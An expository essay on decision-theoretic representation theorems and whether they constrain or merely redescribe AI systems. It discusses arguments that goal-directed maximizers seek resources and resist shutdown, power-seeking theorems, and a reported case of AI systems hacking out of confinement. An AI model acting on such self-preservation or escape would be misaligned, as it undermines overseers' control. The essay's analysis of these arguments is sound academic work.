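# Do representation theorems constrain the design of AI systems, or only redescribe them?

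## What a representation theorem says

In decision theory, a representation theorem proves that if preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, they can also be described by a function that gives every option a number, with preferred options getting higher numbers. One common axiom is that the preferences never run in a circle. Usually the theorem also proves the converse, that any preferences such a function describes satisfy the axioms.

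The best-known theorem of this kind appeared in a 1944 book on game theory by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices under risk. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result, and the preferences maximize expected utility, the average of these utilities weighted by the probabilities of the results. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out a similar idea in 1926, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theorem to choices where the probabilities are not given. Later theorems concern groups, whose ranking may amount to maximizing a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and learning machines, whose goal may amount to maximizing a reward.

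People who write about advanced AI often rely on these theorems. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, written in the proof language Lean 4, and presents it as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, reward specification, and safe exploration". Critics reply that any behavior can be described by some utility function, so a theorem about utility functions gives an engineer no guidance. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what it implies for the design of a system.

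### Preferences, lotteries and policies

Decision theorists call anything that chooses an agent, whether it is a person, a company or a program. They use "prefers" just as broadly, without implying anything about feelings. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent ranks L at least as high as M. If L ≽ M holds but M ≽ L does not, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written L ~ M.

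When chance plays no part, an agent that can compare any two of a finite set of options, and whose comparisons are consistent with one another, has ranked the options, and we can assign them numbers that match the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a small example of why such numbers are useless for risky choices. One pair of options is numbered 2 and 4, and another pair 0 and 5. A coin flip over the first pair averages 3, and a coin flip over the second averages 2.5. If we raise the 5 to 10, the order of the four options stays the same, so the new numbers are as good as the old ones, but the second coin flip now averages 5, which is higher than the first.

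Von Neumann and Morgenstern used preferences over lotteries to get numbers that one can sensibly average. An outcome is whatever the agent may end up with, described in as much detail as matters to the agent. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. Lotteries can also have other lotteries as prizes. For example, pL + (1−p)N is the lottery that gives lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise.

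An AI system usually alternates between receiving observations and acting, rather than picking lotteries from a menu. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies agents in this setting and drops the usual assumption that they maximize a reward signal arriving from outside. One motive is that people working on alignment may want a utility function that the user can specify. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to some moment, and a policy is a rule that gives the system's next action, or the probabilities of its next actions, after each possible history. When a policy runs in an environment with some randomness, every complete history has some probability of occurring. The policy therefore yields a lottery, and the theorem applies to rankings of policies as it does to rankings of bets. Somebody still has to decide what counts as an outcome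 of that lottery, such as the final state of the world or the whole history.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem has four axioms, the VNM axioms for short. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives them, they are, for all lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is exactly indifferent between them.
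- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some probability p, M ~ pL + (1−p)N. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, never changes which side the agent favors.

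Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

for a lottery L that yields the outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. (The proof also treats a gamble whose prizes are gambles as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall odds.)

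Each axiom excludes an attitude that a reasonable person might hold. Completeness excludes preferential gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a career as a dancer and one as a doctor in a remote region. This person may prefer neither, even after the dance company offers slightly more pay. Someone who was indifferent would then prefer dancing, so this is a gap. Continuity excludes treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is acceptable for an ordinary gain. Plenty of people say that they would accept no chance of death in exchange for $10, though the encyclopedia points out that the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. An absolute prohibition on causing some disaster has the same problem, since nearly every act carries some tiny chance of causing it.

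The proof builds the utility function, which is simple to do for a finite list of outcomes. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets utility 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good. That gamble's chance of the best outcome becomes the utility of the outcome in between. Independence permits replacing each prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers the gamble with the better chance of the best outcome, so ranking lotteries by expected utility matches the agent's preferences.

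The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes working out an agent's desires from its choices as applying the rule of maximizing expected utility backwards, since the rule is normally used to work out the best choice from the agent's desires. The textbook also gives a case where this method fails. An agent ranks c above a and below b, but prefers c to every gamble between a and b, however good the odds of b. No utility assigned to c can fit all of these preferences.

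Preferences fix the utility function only up to scale and zero point. The construction began by arbitrarily calling the worst outcome 0 and the best 1, but 20 and 30 would have worked as well. If u represents the preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, because every lottery's expected utility EU becomes a·EU + b and the order of the lotteries does not change. The standard comparison is with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit have different units and zeros but neither is more correct. Once two outcomes have their numbers, though, the preferences determine the rest. If someone is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam), then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, whether the three utilities are 0, 0.75 and 1 or 1, 4 and 5.

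So one gap in utility can be three times another, but an outcome has twice the utility of another, or a utility of 5, only relative to a chosen scale. One also cannot compare utilities across agents. Two people may rank every lottery over the three cities identically even though one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities.

### A choice that no utility function fits

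Suppose a delivery robot ranks three outcomes from best to worst: the parcel arrives today (A), it arrives tomorrow (B), or it is lost (C). The robot's operator sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Tests show that the robot is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, so u(B) = 0.7.

The robot now has two routes. On the back road the parcel is equally likely to arrive today or tomorrow and never goes missing. On the highway it arrives today with probability 80%, and otherwise it is lost. The expected utilities are

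back road: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

highway: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80

A robot that satisfies the axioms takes the back road. Changing the utility scale does not change this. With B at 1 and C at 0, the same indifference puts A at 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so the back road scores 1.21 and the highway 1.14. In general, the back road leads by 0.05 × (u(A) − u(C)), which is positive whenever arriving today has a higher utility than getting lost. If the robot still prefers the highway, no utility function over these three outcomes represents its preferences. So once the outcomes are fixed, the theorem does rule out some preferences.

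Real people end up in this position. The French economist Maurice Allais described the classic case in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it using a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, which leaves $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 or $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many of the same people then choose the chance of $2,500.

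In utilities, the first preference implies that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money satisfies both inequalities. The two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect which option is preferred.

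### One number per outcome

The theorem also shows that, under the axioms, a single number can summarize the robot's preferences over uncountably many lotteries. The lotteries over its three outcomes can be drawn as the points of a triangle whose corners are the three sure things. A ranking of those points could in principle be arbitrarily complicated, but the axioms require the lotteries that the robot finds equally good to lie on parallel straight lines, and the number 0.7 sets their slope. From that one measured indifference, the operator can work out the robot's preference between any two routes, provided that the odds are known and only the parcel's fate matters.

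*Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the interesting part of the theorem is that one number for each outcome encodes a ranking of infinitely many lotteries. How compact this encoding is depends on the list of outcomes. Ten outcomes need eight numbers beyond the two that set the scale. If the outcomes are whole histories, a system that picks one of ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ action sequences, each with its own number, even before counting the observations.

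### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as at a roulette table. Savage's theorem is meant for cases where the agent has to form its own estimates, as a robot on a real road must do with traffic. It replaces lotteries with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For instance, cracking one more egg into the pan gives a large omelet if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage stated seven postulates about preferences among acts, some of them similar to the VNM axioms. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) summarizes the result, preferences satisfy the postulates if and only if they agree with expected utility for some utility function and exactly one probability measure. Preferences can reveal probabilities through choices between bets. If an agent can bet on rain or on snow tomorrow for the same prize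 and picks rain, it is treating rain as more likely. Savage's stronger conclusion requires stronger assumptions. The agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including acts nobody could perform, such as one that results in a miserable walk in the rain whether or not it rains.

### When a theorem constrains a design

A representation theorem constrains a design if it rules out a system that a designer could otherwise build, or if it requires the designer to build the system differently. Otherwise it only redescribes the design, giving the designer a new vocabulary for the same set of possible systems. Four questions help determine which it does in a given case.

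1. Does someone describe the options before seeing the behavior? The robot on the highway fits no utility function because the operator had settled on three outcomes beforehand. An observer who may add a fourth afterwards, say "arrives today by highway", can find a function that fits. Some philosophers treat Allais's choices in the same way, by counting $0 with regret as a different outcome from plain $0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if every violation can be cured like this, expected utility theory is "effectively vacuous" as a standard.

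2. Does the theorem rule out a system that someone could build? Excluding a pattern of preferences on paper is not yet enough. The pattern has to belong to a machine that an engineer could otherwise have made, and it has to show up in choices that the machine can face. Savage's postulates, for one, reach far beyond any such choices.

3. Does anything penalize breaking the axioms, or does the designer want the system to keep them? The VNM theorem is a conditional, and nothing in it concerns the fate of an agent that violates the condition. The formal model of alignment in *From Axioms to Algorithms* starts from an AI system whose preferences already respect the axioms, so the computer's check covers what follows from them and not whether any system will have them. Pressure to conform would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts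 one by one and that leave it worse off by its own preferences. Or the designer may simply write the axioms into the specification.

4. Can the designer get the utilities or weights before the decision, and do they do any work in making it? In the proof, the preferences come first and the numbers afterwards. An agent that satisfies Savage's postulates behaves as if it had a probability measure and a utility function, but as *On rereading Savage* notes, it need not be aware of either. The same paper adds that in practice it is much easier to go the other way, assuming the probabilities and utilities first and then working out the preferences. An engineer who does that has put the numbers inside the machine, where changing one of them can change what the machine does. An engineer who can only recover them from the finished machine's choices has a summary of those choices.

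## Why any behavior can be described as maximizing something

The claim that any behavior fits some utility function has a short proof. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, popularized it in 2018 in reply to an argument that advanced AI is dangerous by default. The argument's first premise is that a system much more intelligent than people would find and repair any inconsistency they could spot in its choices, so it would look to them like an expected-utility maximizer. The second is that expected-utility maximizers are dangerous, because almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

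Shah accepted the first step but denied that the conclusion follows. In a reply, Ronny Fernandez summarizes the objection as two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that some behavior is not goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) explains "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, which is the property behind the worry about resources and shutdown.

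### Shah's construction

Take any policy π and define a utility for each step, where h is the history so far and a is the system's next action:

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The utility of a whole run is the sum of the utilities of its steps. In a run of ten steps, a system that follows π scores 10, the highest possible total, while a system that departs from π three times scores 7. So π maximizes U. The proof doesn't depend on what π is, so it applies to a chess program, a thermostat or even a rock, if we count staying still as the rock's policy.

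An even simpler method is to give every outcome the same utility. Every policy then maximizes utility, because no policy can do better than any other. Shah's function is less trivial because it singles out one policy as the best.

Shah's main example is a robot that just twitches. Suppose a random number generator makes it twitch left or right at each step. If the generator is ordinary software, its starting number determines the whole sequence, say left, right, right, left. U then gives 1 to a left twitch at the first step, 1 to a right twitch at the second, and so on, so the robot gets the maximum utility. If the randomness comes from physical noise, the policy doesn't determine a single action at each step. An observer can still wait until the run ends and give utility 1 to exactly what happened, including a breakdown at step 500 if there was one.

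A robot that tries to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to prevent its own breakdown, and perhaps to acquire spare parts and a reliable power supply. It might move identically to the first robot for 499 steps, and both maximize a utility function, but only the robot that tries to twitch poses the risk in the original argument. The first robot's utility function also doesn't help anyone predict step 501, because nobody can write down that part of the function until the step has happened. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise points out that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

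Shah also considers a deterministic universe that an AI system can predict perfectly. Lotteries never come up there, so the VNM axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. Yet a powerful AI system would seem no safer in that universe than in ours. If so, the danger must come from which outcomes the system ranks highest, which the theorem does not constrain, rather than from the theorem's account of how to average over risks.

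### Rewards that depend on the whole history

A version of the construction appeared the same year in a research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues. They proposed training AI systems on rewards from a learned model, and they let the reward depend on the entire history. To reward a given policy, they define H as the set of histories that the policy can produce. The system receives reward 1 at a step if and only if its history so far belongs to H.

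One of the agenda's authors pointed out that this differs from Shah's formula in a way that can matter. Suppose that runs last at most ten steps, and that π works for two steps and then presses its own off switch, which ends the run. After any history in which it had missed the switch, π would keep working. Under Shah's formula, following π earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A system that keeps working instead of pressing the switch earns 0 at step three but 1 at each of the other nine steps, for a total of 9. The formula is meant to describe π, but it gives a higher total to a system that never turns itself off.

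The formula can be corrected by giving no reward after the first deviation. Rewarding only histories in H does this automatically, because a history that has left H can never return to it. The system that ignores the switch now earns 2, and π is the best policy again. Shah agreed, and said the original formula assumed runs that never end. Deviating adds no extra steps to such runs, so either version works, provided that later rewards count for slightly less and the totals stay finite.

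This flexibility helps designers who want to convey people's intentions through rewards, because they can specify any deterministic policy this way. But they have to know the policy before writing down H, so the reward adds nothing to what they already know about the policy.

### What determinism adds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "intentional stance" to mean explaining a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) developed a mathematical version of this idea and worked out which systems it covers.

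An observer who knows a system's complete policy, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, can invent a control problem for it. The problem is an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor values and, at some steps, registers a success that the system may not be able to see. A policy is optimal if it maximizes the probability of at least one success. On this interpretation, the imaginary environment, which need not resemble the real one, represents what the system believes, and success represents what it wants.

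Every policy is optimal for some control problem, since all policies tie when success is impossible. McGregor and colleagues therefore asked which policies are *uniquely* optimal for some problem, and proved that these are exactly the deterministic ones. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. If it is optimal, the policies in the mixture must be optimal too, so it is not uniquely optimal. Conversely, for any deterministic policy there is an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible. The permanent loss of reward in the corrected version of Shah's formula works the same way.

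The theorem means that a robot that twitches on physical noise is never the unique solution to a control problem, because some robot with a fixed pattern of twitches will always do equally well. Every deterministic system, however, is the unique solution to some control problem. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", since one might have hoped to recognize agents by some special feature of their behavior. The interpretations are also far less constrained than in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, where the preferences fix the utilities up to scale and zero point. Here one policy may be the unique solution to many very different problems. One of them is always the problem in which the system must do exactly what it does or fail, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that it will rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real system that way.

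Limits on memory change the result. In a simple version of decision theory's absent-minded driver problem, a driver succeeds only by taking the second exit from a highway, but cannot tell on reaching an exit whether it is the first or the second. A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who never exits misses both. A driver who exits with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability (1 − p)p, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The uniquely best policy for a driver without memory is therefore random. McGregor and colleagues think that such limits may eventually help to identify which attributions of goals are useful, but their framework does not yet rank them.

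### How finely to describe the outcomes

Shah's function can fit any behavior because it treats the whole history, including the system's own actions, as the outcome. In the delivery robot example, the theorem rules out less and less behavior as outcomes are described in more detail. Once the route counts as part of the outcome, a preference for the highway fits a utility function. If "today by highway" has a utility of 1.1, the highway has an expected utility of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the back road.

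Even under this finer description, some preferences can't be described as maximizing expected utility. Suppose the highway's odds of delivery today vary with the weather, and the robot strictly prefers the highway when the odds are 75% or 80% but strictly prefers the back road when they are 78%. The highway's expected utility changes linearly with the odds, so if it is higher than the back road's fixed score at 75% and 80%, it must also be higher at 78%, whatever numbers the operator assigns. But if the odds are part of the outcome, "today by highway on a 78% day" gets its own number, and the robot can again be described as a maximizer. A complete history includes the odds, if the robot observed them, along with much else.

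The philosopher James Dreier had made a similar argument about people in the 1996 paper "Rational Preference". Someone who picks X over Y, then Y over Z, and then Z over X appears to have cyclic preferences, but has broken no axiom if Y offered alongside X and Y offered later alongside Z count as different options. To establish a cycle, an observer would need to know the person's preference between those two options, and no menu can offer both. Dreier calls a preference of this kind impractical, and concludes that behavior alone never reveals a cycle. One remedy is to ask people whether the difference between the two Ys matters to them. A machine such as a twitching robot cannot answer, so somebody has to decide this in its specification.

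Dreier also thinks it is misleading to treat "maximize expected utility" as advice. If a person's preferences violate the axioms, the person has no utility function to maximize. If they satisfy the axioms, the person is already maximizing expected utility. So the only advice a person could follow is to obey the axioms.

One objection to Shah is that engineers can do more than watch a single run. They can copy a program and test the copies under different odds and with different options. Shah conceded that, given this sort of evidence, the claim that a program maximizes expected utility is not vacuous. Such tests could catch the 78% day, for example, but only if the engineers don't count each new test condition as part of a new outcome.

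### Histories and snapshots

An obvious fix is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at some moment. Consider an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each by enough to pay a penny for the swap. Starting with an apple, it trades for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and ends up three cents poorer with the fruit it started with. If only the final fruit and money matter, and more money is better, no utility function makes these trades optimal. If utility can depend on the history of trades, the agent may value going around the circle enough to pay three cents for it.

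But snapshots leave out a lot that people care about, such as whether the money in a bank account came from work or theft. They also don't always block Shah's construction, because a detailed enough snapshot contains traces of the past. If the state of the world includes the robot's log files, a utility function over states can reward the robot for exactly the actions in the log, and the construction still works. Blocking it requires a coarse description, perhaps one that covers only the features of the world that people care about.

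One intermediate proposal lets an agent care how long the world stays in each state but does not let its preference between two states reverse as the durations grow in proportion. Arbitrary patterns of 0s and 1s over histories would violate that condition. In standard reinforcement learning, rewards depend only on the current state and action, which makes some goals impossible to express. Any of these restrictions gives "maximizes a utility function" some content. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires none of them, since it applies to whatever set of outcomes one chooses.

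### Whether training makes outcomes matter

In a recent exchange about where such a restriction might come from, one commenter objected that Shah's argument misses how the reasoning about coherence works in practice. The commenter argued that nearly any reinforcement learning environment grades later outcomes. Strategies that run in circles waste effort and get lower grades, so training removes them, as evolution does in animals. An AI system could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories with circular trades, but training would remove that preference. The commenter cited a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case of AI systems acting coherently enough to hack their way out of confinement.

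The person replying called this a good argument, and exactly the kind of extra premise that Shah had asked for. On this view, the case for danger has two parts. The first is a reason to think that outcomes are what the system cares about. The second is the claim that, if so, a highly capable system will show instrumental convergence, which means pursuing things that are useful for very different goals, such as resources and self-preservation. The second part is not enough on its own, because a system could perfectly satisfy some desires, such as a desire to reject all planning and act at random from moment to moment, without showing instrumental convergence. The person replying did expect future powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, partly because developers already train models on whether a final answer checks out. But no theorem guarantees this, and the person replying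 saw that gap as an important opening for work on alignment.

The reply seems right about the logic, and the objection seems right that the premise is often true. How far the objection applies depends on what developers grade during training. Training removes a preference only if acting on it lowers reward. A preference about how to do a task can survive if it doesn't lower reward, and developers can reinforce it by grading the intermediate steps. So the pressure toward caring about outcomes comes from the grading, which developers can change, and not from the representation theorem. Grace defends a weaker link, on which coherence makes some behaviors more likely without excluding any. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticizes the use of instrumental convergence to interpret the attack and argues that the concept is too murky to have made meaningful predictions.

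### Whether the utility function is simple

Another premise is that a real system's utility function must be fairly simple. A robot that distinguishes ten possible observations at each of 100 steps could face 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. No machine can store a separate arbitrary response to each, so any buildable policy must have a compact description.

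A short policy need not have a goal, though. "Always twitch left" is about as short as policies get, and the matching utility function, 1 for a left twitch and 0 for anything else, is hardly longer. Shah's formula turns any short policy into a short utility function over histories. Simplicity can therefore help only if it applies to the whole explanation of the behavior. Fernandez suggests comparing two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and selects the one with the highest utility. The second is longer and predicts no better. On this proposal, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as a maximizer. The choice of programming language can shift the comparison, but only by a fixed amount.

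In Fernandez's second version, a system *seems* goal-directed to somebody if treating it as a maximizer is that person's best way of predicting it. Shah objected that many people without technical training understand their laptops best in this way, yet have no reason to fear a laptop takeover. One answer is that mice also have goals without being dangerous, and that the danger grows with how powerfully a system optimizes. A more practical difficulty is that checking whether the maximizer model predicts best may require working out the system's behavior first. Anyone who could do that could check directly whether the system will deceive its users.

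The simplicity of a utility function also affects how much harm an error in it does. If a compact function is built on a broad concept, such as human happiness, a mistake in the concept affects every situation where it applies. One mistaken entry in a long list of acceptable histories might permit a history in which someone stubs a toe. The common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe therefore makes more sense for the compact function.

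### Whether the reward function is typical

The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally formulated instrumental convergence as a claim about a wide range of goals. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad observes that leading arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power depend on this claim, and disputes that step. Two mathematical approaches try to prove something like it, and each needs a premise that excludes the twitching robot. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed that extra resources let the agent reach strictly higher utility, which is false of the twitching robot because resources do nothing for it. If an agent meets this assumption and is also indifferent to the region where people live, it will use up whatever is useful there.

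Alex Turner studies what holds for most reward functions. In the basic version, he draws the reward of each state independently from the same distribution and considers an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. For most of these reward functions, the best policy steers toward parts of the future that keep more final states within reach, which Turner treats as a form of seeking power. Some reward functions favor twitching or doing nothing, but they are atypical.

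The result depends on what the rewards are assigned to. Suppose a controller sends three commands to a robot arm, each either 0 or 1. If the first command is 0, the arm disconnects and hangs in one position whatever the later commands are. If it is 1, the next two commands put the arm in one of four positions. If each of the five possible final states gets an independent random reward from the same continuous distribution, the best state requires a connected arm with probability 4/5. If each of the eight command sequences gets such a reward instead, the best sequence disconnects the arm with probability 1/2, because four of the sequences begin with 0. The tendency to keep options open therefore disappears, even though the machine is the same.

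Developers do not choose rewards at random, either. Turner acknowledged that the rewards people choose may not follow the assumed distribution, but thought that the theorems still reveal a lot about the underlying pressures. A more general form of the result holds for other distributions, although one then cannot tell in advance which final states they favor. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* likewise uses decision theory to examine agents whose basic desires are random. Turner has since taken the narrower view that the theorems are informative about utility functions that a system represents internally and uses to plan, but not about the policies that would be optimal for its training reward.

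## Being describable as a maximizer and being one

Turner's narrower view relies on the difference between systems that store a utility function and consult it when they plan, and systems whose choices an observer can merely summarize with one. Representation theorems do not distinguish the two. Suppose someone fixes a sensible list of outcomes in advance, and an agent's preferences over them satisfy every axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then supplies utilities, and Savage's supplies probabilities as well. Neither theorem establishes whether anything inside the agent corresponds to these numbers and produces its choices.

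### The bank machine and Sherlock Holmes

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the theorems alone give no reason to think that a system describable as a maximizer is one. One can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though there is no teller inside it.

Meacham and Weisberg's main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected-utility maximizer. A blow to the head then gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers and carries out the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem takes only preferences as input, so it gives Holmes the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, even though they no longer match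 his beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a mind, on the grounds that desires necessarily shape preferences, requires a premise about how minds work that the theorem doesn't contain.

They then pose a dilemma for anyone who adds such a premise. It might be an empirical claim. The strongest version is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their beliefs and desires. Allais's choices count against this, and so does ordinary shopping. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One can always add the joy of a bargain to the utilities, but then "utility" just means whatever remains of a preference after subtracting the effect of beliefs. A weaker claim is that the numbers are approximately right, but psychologists have other theories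 that predict people's choices better. The weakest is that the numbers would be right if people did satisfy the axioms. There is no evidence for or against this, because nobody has met such people, and they might reach their preferences by an entirely different rule.

Alternatively, the premise might be a definition, so that "utility" means the number the theorem provides. Nobody can refute a definition, but this one gives no reason to think that these numbers correspond to what people ordinarily call desires. It also makes "maximize expected utility" empty as advice, for the reason Dreier gave.

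The evidence about shoppers doesn't carry over to machines, which engineers can inspect. If engineers wrote a planner that computes expected utilities, they know from the code that it contains a utility function. For a trained neural network, somebody would have to find out whether it contains one.

The same gap limits what the axioms can require. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, drinking a glass of fine whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he prefers to pour it down the sink and does so. He breaks no axiom as long as his preferences match those of some possible puritan who maximizes expected utility. Similarly, a test showing that a robot's choices satisfy the axioms would not show that the robot pursues the goal stored in its memory.

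### The same choices from different numbers

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences we can represent with probabilities can also be represented with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Savage's theorem yields exactly one probability measure only if we assume that the agent combines probabilities with utilities by the expected-utility rule. If we change both the degrees of belief and the rule, the choices can stay the same.

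Zynda's example replaces each probability p with c = 9p + 1. If the delivery robot gives a storm a probability of 0.4, the new numbers are 4.6 for a storm, 6.4 for no storm, and 10 for anything certain. These numbers aren't probabilities on any scale, because 4.6 and 6.4 add up to 11, not 10. The new rule scores an option by calculating c × u − u for each event, where u is the utility of the option's outcome in that event, and adding up the results. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, every option scores nine times its expected utility, so the ranking can't change.

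For example, suppose that on the highway the parcel arrives today if there is no storm (utility 1) and is lost if there is one (utility 0). On the back road it arrives tomorrow in either case (utility 0.7). The usual rule gives

highway: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

back road: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7

and Zynda's rule gives

highway: (6.4 × 1 − 1) + (4.6 × 0 − 0) = 5.4

back road: (6.4 × 0.7 − 0.7) + (4.6 × 0.7 − 0.7) = 6.3

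Both rules favor the back road, and they agree about every other choice too.

Zynda sees three ways to keep the claim that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability. One can deny that degrees of belief are real features of a mind. One can treat them as purely comparative, so that "a storm is less likely than no storm" describes something real but "0.4" does not. Or one can argue separately, perhaps on grounds of simplicity, that the probabilities are the only true description.

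Meacham and Weisberg object that the comparative view discards too much. People decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that their confidence differs by a lot in the first pair and by little in the second, but the comparative view can't represent how large a difference is.

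### Which differences are real

The philosopher Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a way to tell whether two descriptions of an agent differ only in notation or attribute different states of mind to it. Constructivists hold that preferences come first and that probabilities and utilities only summarize them, so they treat all descriptions that fit the same preferences as equivalent. Realists hold that probabilities and utilities stand for something in the agent that exists apart from its preferences and helps to cause them, so they have to say which descriptions attribute the same thing to the agent.

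Elliott is a realist but regards Zynda's numbers as harmless, and compares them with lengths to explain why. Rods of 2 and 3 meters, laid end to end, measure 5 meters. We could instead record a length of x meters as 10ˣ, so that the rods measure 100 and 1,000 and together measure 100,000. We would then multiply lengths instead of adding them, and would have to rewrite the laws of physics that involve length, but the rods would be the same.

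Roughly, Elliott counts two decision theories as equivalent if one fixed rule translates the degrees of belief, a separate fixed rule translates the utilities, and every combination of beliefs and utilities leads to the same preferences before and after translation. Zynda's version meets this condition, since 9p + 1 translates the beliefs and the utilities stay the same.

Other rewritings also preserve every choice but fail the test. Suppose a pessimistic robot puts the chance of a storm at 0.5, not 0.4, but cares about the parcel 1.2 times as much as the original robot in clear weather and 0.8 times as much in a storm. The highway scores 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the back road scores 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.7, just as before. The two robots give every option the same score because the distorted utilities cancel the distorted forecast. Savage's theorem attributes a forecast of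 0.4 to both, since it assumes that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the weather. In Elliott's view they have different psychologies, because no fixed rule turns the original robot's utility for each outcome into one that also varies with the weather.

The difference becomes visible if an engineer gives both robots a new weather module, which puts the chance of a storm at 0.35. The original robot still takes the back road, which now leads by 0.70 to 0.65. The pessimistic robot switches to the highway, which leads by 0.78 to 0.74. A robot that runs on Zynda's numbers, with the forecast converted to 4.15, continues to behave like the original. So two systems that make identical choices today can respond differently to the same change, and the representation theorem does not show which of them an engineer has.

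### Utilities as summaries

The constructivist view is most convincing when prediction is the only aim. Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* quotes Savage and the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They judged this hypothesis only by the accuracy of its predictions, regardless of what psychologists discover about how people decide. The philosopher James Joyce likewise asks only that an outsider who knows a rational agent's preferences be able to represent them in terms of expected utility.

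Meacham and Weisberg respond that on this reading the theorem adds nothing to the case for maximizing, because acting as if you maximized expected utility requires only that you satisfy the axioms, which the theorem already assumes. That seems right, but utilities are still useful for prediction because they summarize many preferences compactly.

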